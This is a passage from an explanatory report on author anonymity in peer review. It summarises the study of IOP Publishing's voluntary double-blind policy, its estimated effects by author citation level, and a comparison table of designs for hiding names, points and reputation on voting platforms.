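IOP's next step provides better evidence. Between November 2020 and December 2021, 49 of its 57 journals began encouraging authors to remove their names, without checking whether they did. IOP Publishing's *Can offering choice to researchers reduce researcher bias* explains that the company made anonymity voluntary to give authors a choice and to help it study the effects. Compulsory anonymity would also have meant more work for editors. IOP told Smirnova and colleagues that about half of the manuscripts sent to its journals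 that required anonymity still contained identifying details, and estimated that full enforcement would take editors another 1,878 hours a year.

Because the journals switched in different months, Smirnova and colleagues could compare changes at journals that had switched with changes over the same period at those that hadn't. They had data on 156,015 submissions and measured prestige by the first author's earlier citations. The table shows the policy's estimated effect in percentage points, including its effect on authors who kept their names on their submissions.

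| First author's earlier citations | Chance of a positive first review | Chance of acceptance after review |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.4 | +5.6 |
| 1 to 100 | −1.8 | −4.6 |
| Over 100 | −1.0 | −2.2 |

Chance could explain both figures in the bottom row. The policy had no clear effect on editors' decisions about which papers to send for review. We would expect this, since editors could see the names both before and after the change. The effects on acceptance were larger than those on reviews, probably because editors tend to follow the most negative reviewer, so one changed review can determine whether a paper is accepted.

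Authors removed their names from 22% of papers after the policy began. Those with over 100 citations did so less often, for 19% of their papers. The share was over 30% in environmental and engineering fields and below 10% in theoretical ones. Women's odds of choosing anonymity were about 20% higher than men's. Unravelling was therefore far from complete. Many well-known authors may not have expected to benefit from their names, or thought anonymous review was fairer.

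How a journal presents the choice may matter too. IOP announced that it was moving all its journals to double-blind review, so a missing name could just mean that the author had followed the instructions. But the data end in February 2022, at most 15 months after a journal switched, and unravelling may take longer than that because authors and reviewers need time to learn what others do.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. If the policy worked only through the papers that authors anonymised, removing the name raised an uncited author's chance of acceptance by 19 percentage points, a large effect compared with those in most field studies of peer review. Authors with 1 to 100 citations appear to have lost more than those with over 100, the opposite of what a simple preference for prestige would produce, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure which group lost more. The researchers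 found citation records for only about half of the lead authors.

The study also can't show what reviewers thought when they saw no name. A journal could find out by sending the same anonymous paper to two groups of reviewers, telling one group that the author had chosen anonymity and the other that the journal required it. If the first group gave lower marks, it would mean that reviewers mark authors down for choosing to hide their names.

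Readers who lack one fact may also rely more on other facts. Smirnova and colleagues cite research by Agan and Starr (2018) on American rules that stopped employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. The racial gap in employment grew, apparently because employers used race to guess who had a record. Similarly, a reader who can't see an author's name might mark down work for imperfect English.

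### How the designs compare

The table rates each design against showing names, points and badges to everyone. "E" marks a judgment that rests at least partly on an experiment or on the staggered change at IOP, and "R" marks one that rests on reasoning, simulation or a platform's own account. Several experiments tested only part of the design. For example, the evidence that people rate authors more fairly when they vote before seeing names comes from studies that hid the names and never revealed them.

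| Design | Fair hearing | Accurate ranking | Motivation | Accountability | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote first, name afterwards | Better (E) | Better with many independent voters (R) | Authors keep credit (R) | Kept (R) | Harder to return favours (E) |
| Names hidden from a random sample | Better for widely read posts (E) | Better for widely read posts (R) | Little change (R) | Kept (R) | Better, if organisers can't identify posts another way (R) |
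| Reputation used but not shown on the post | Better, unless voters look up the record (R) | Better if the record is accurate (R) | Some public credit lost (R) | Kept through aliases or private records (R) | Better against new accounts, weak against campaigns (R) |
| Name shown, points hidden | Slightly better for authors nobody recognises (R) | Unclear (R) | Less visible reward (R) | Kept (R) | Less reason to collect points dishonestly (R) |
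| Votes corrected for reputation | Better on average, wrong for some authors (R) | Depends on the estimate (R) | May discourage leading authors (R) | Kept (R) | May encourage second accounts (R) |
| Attention reserved for newcomers | More posts get readers (R) | Better if each post gets enough views (R) | Better for newcomers who get votes (E) | Little change (R) | Worse, because spammers get views too (R) |
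| Author chooses anonymity | Better for uncited authors (E) | Unclear (R) | Authors can keep credit (R) | Kept if the platform knows the author (R) | Authors can hide or reveal names to suit themselves (R) |
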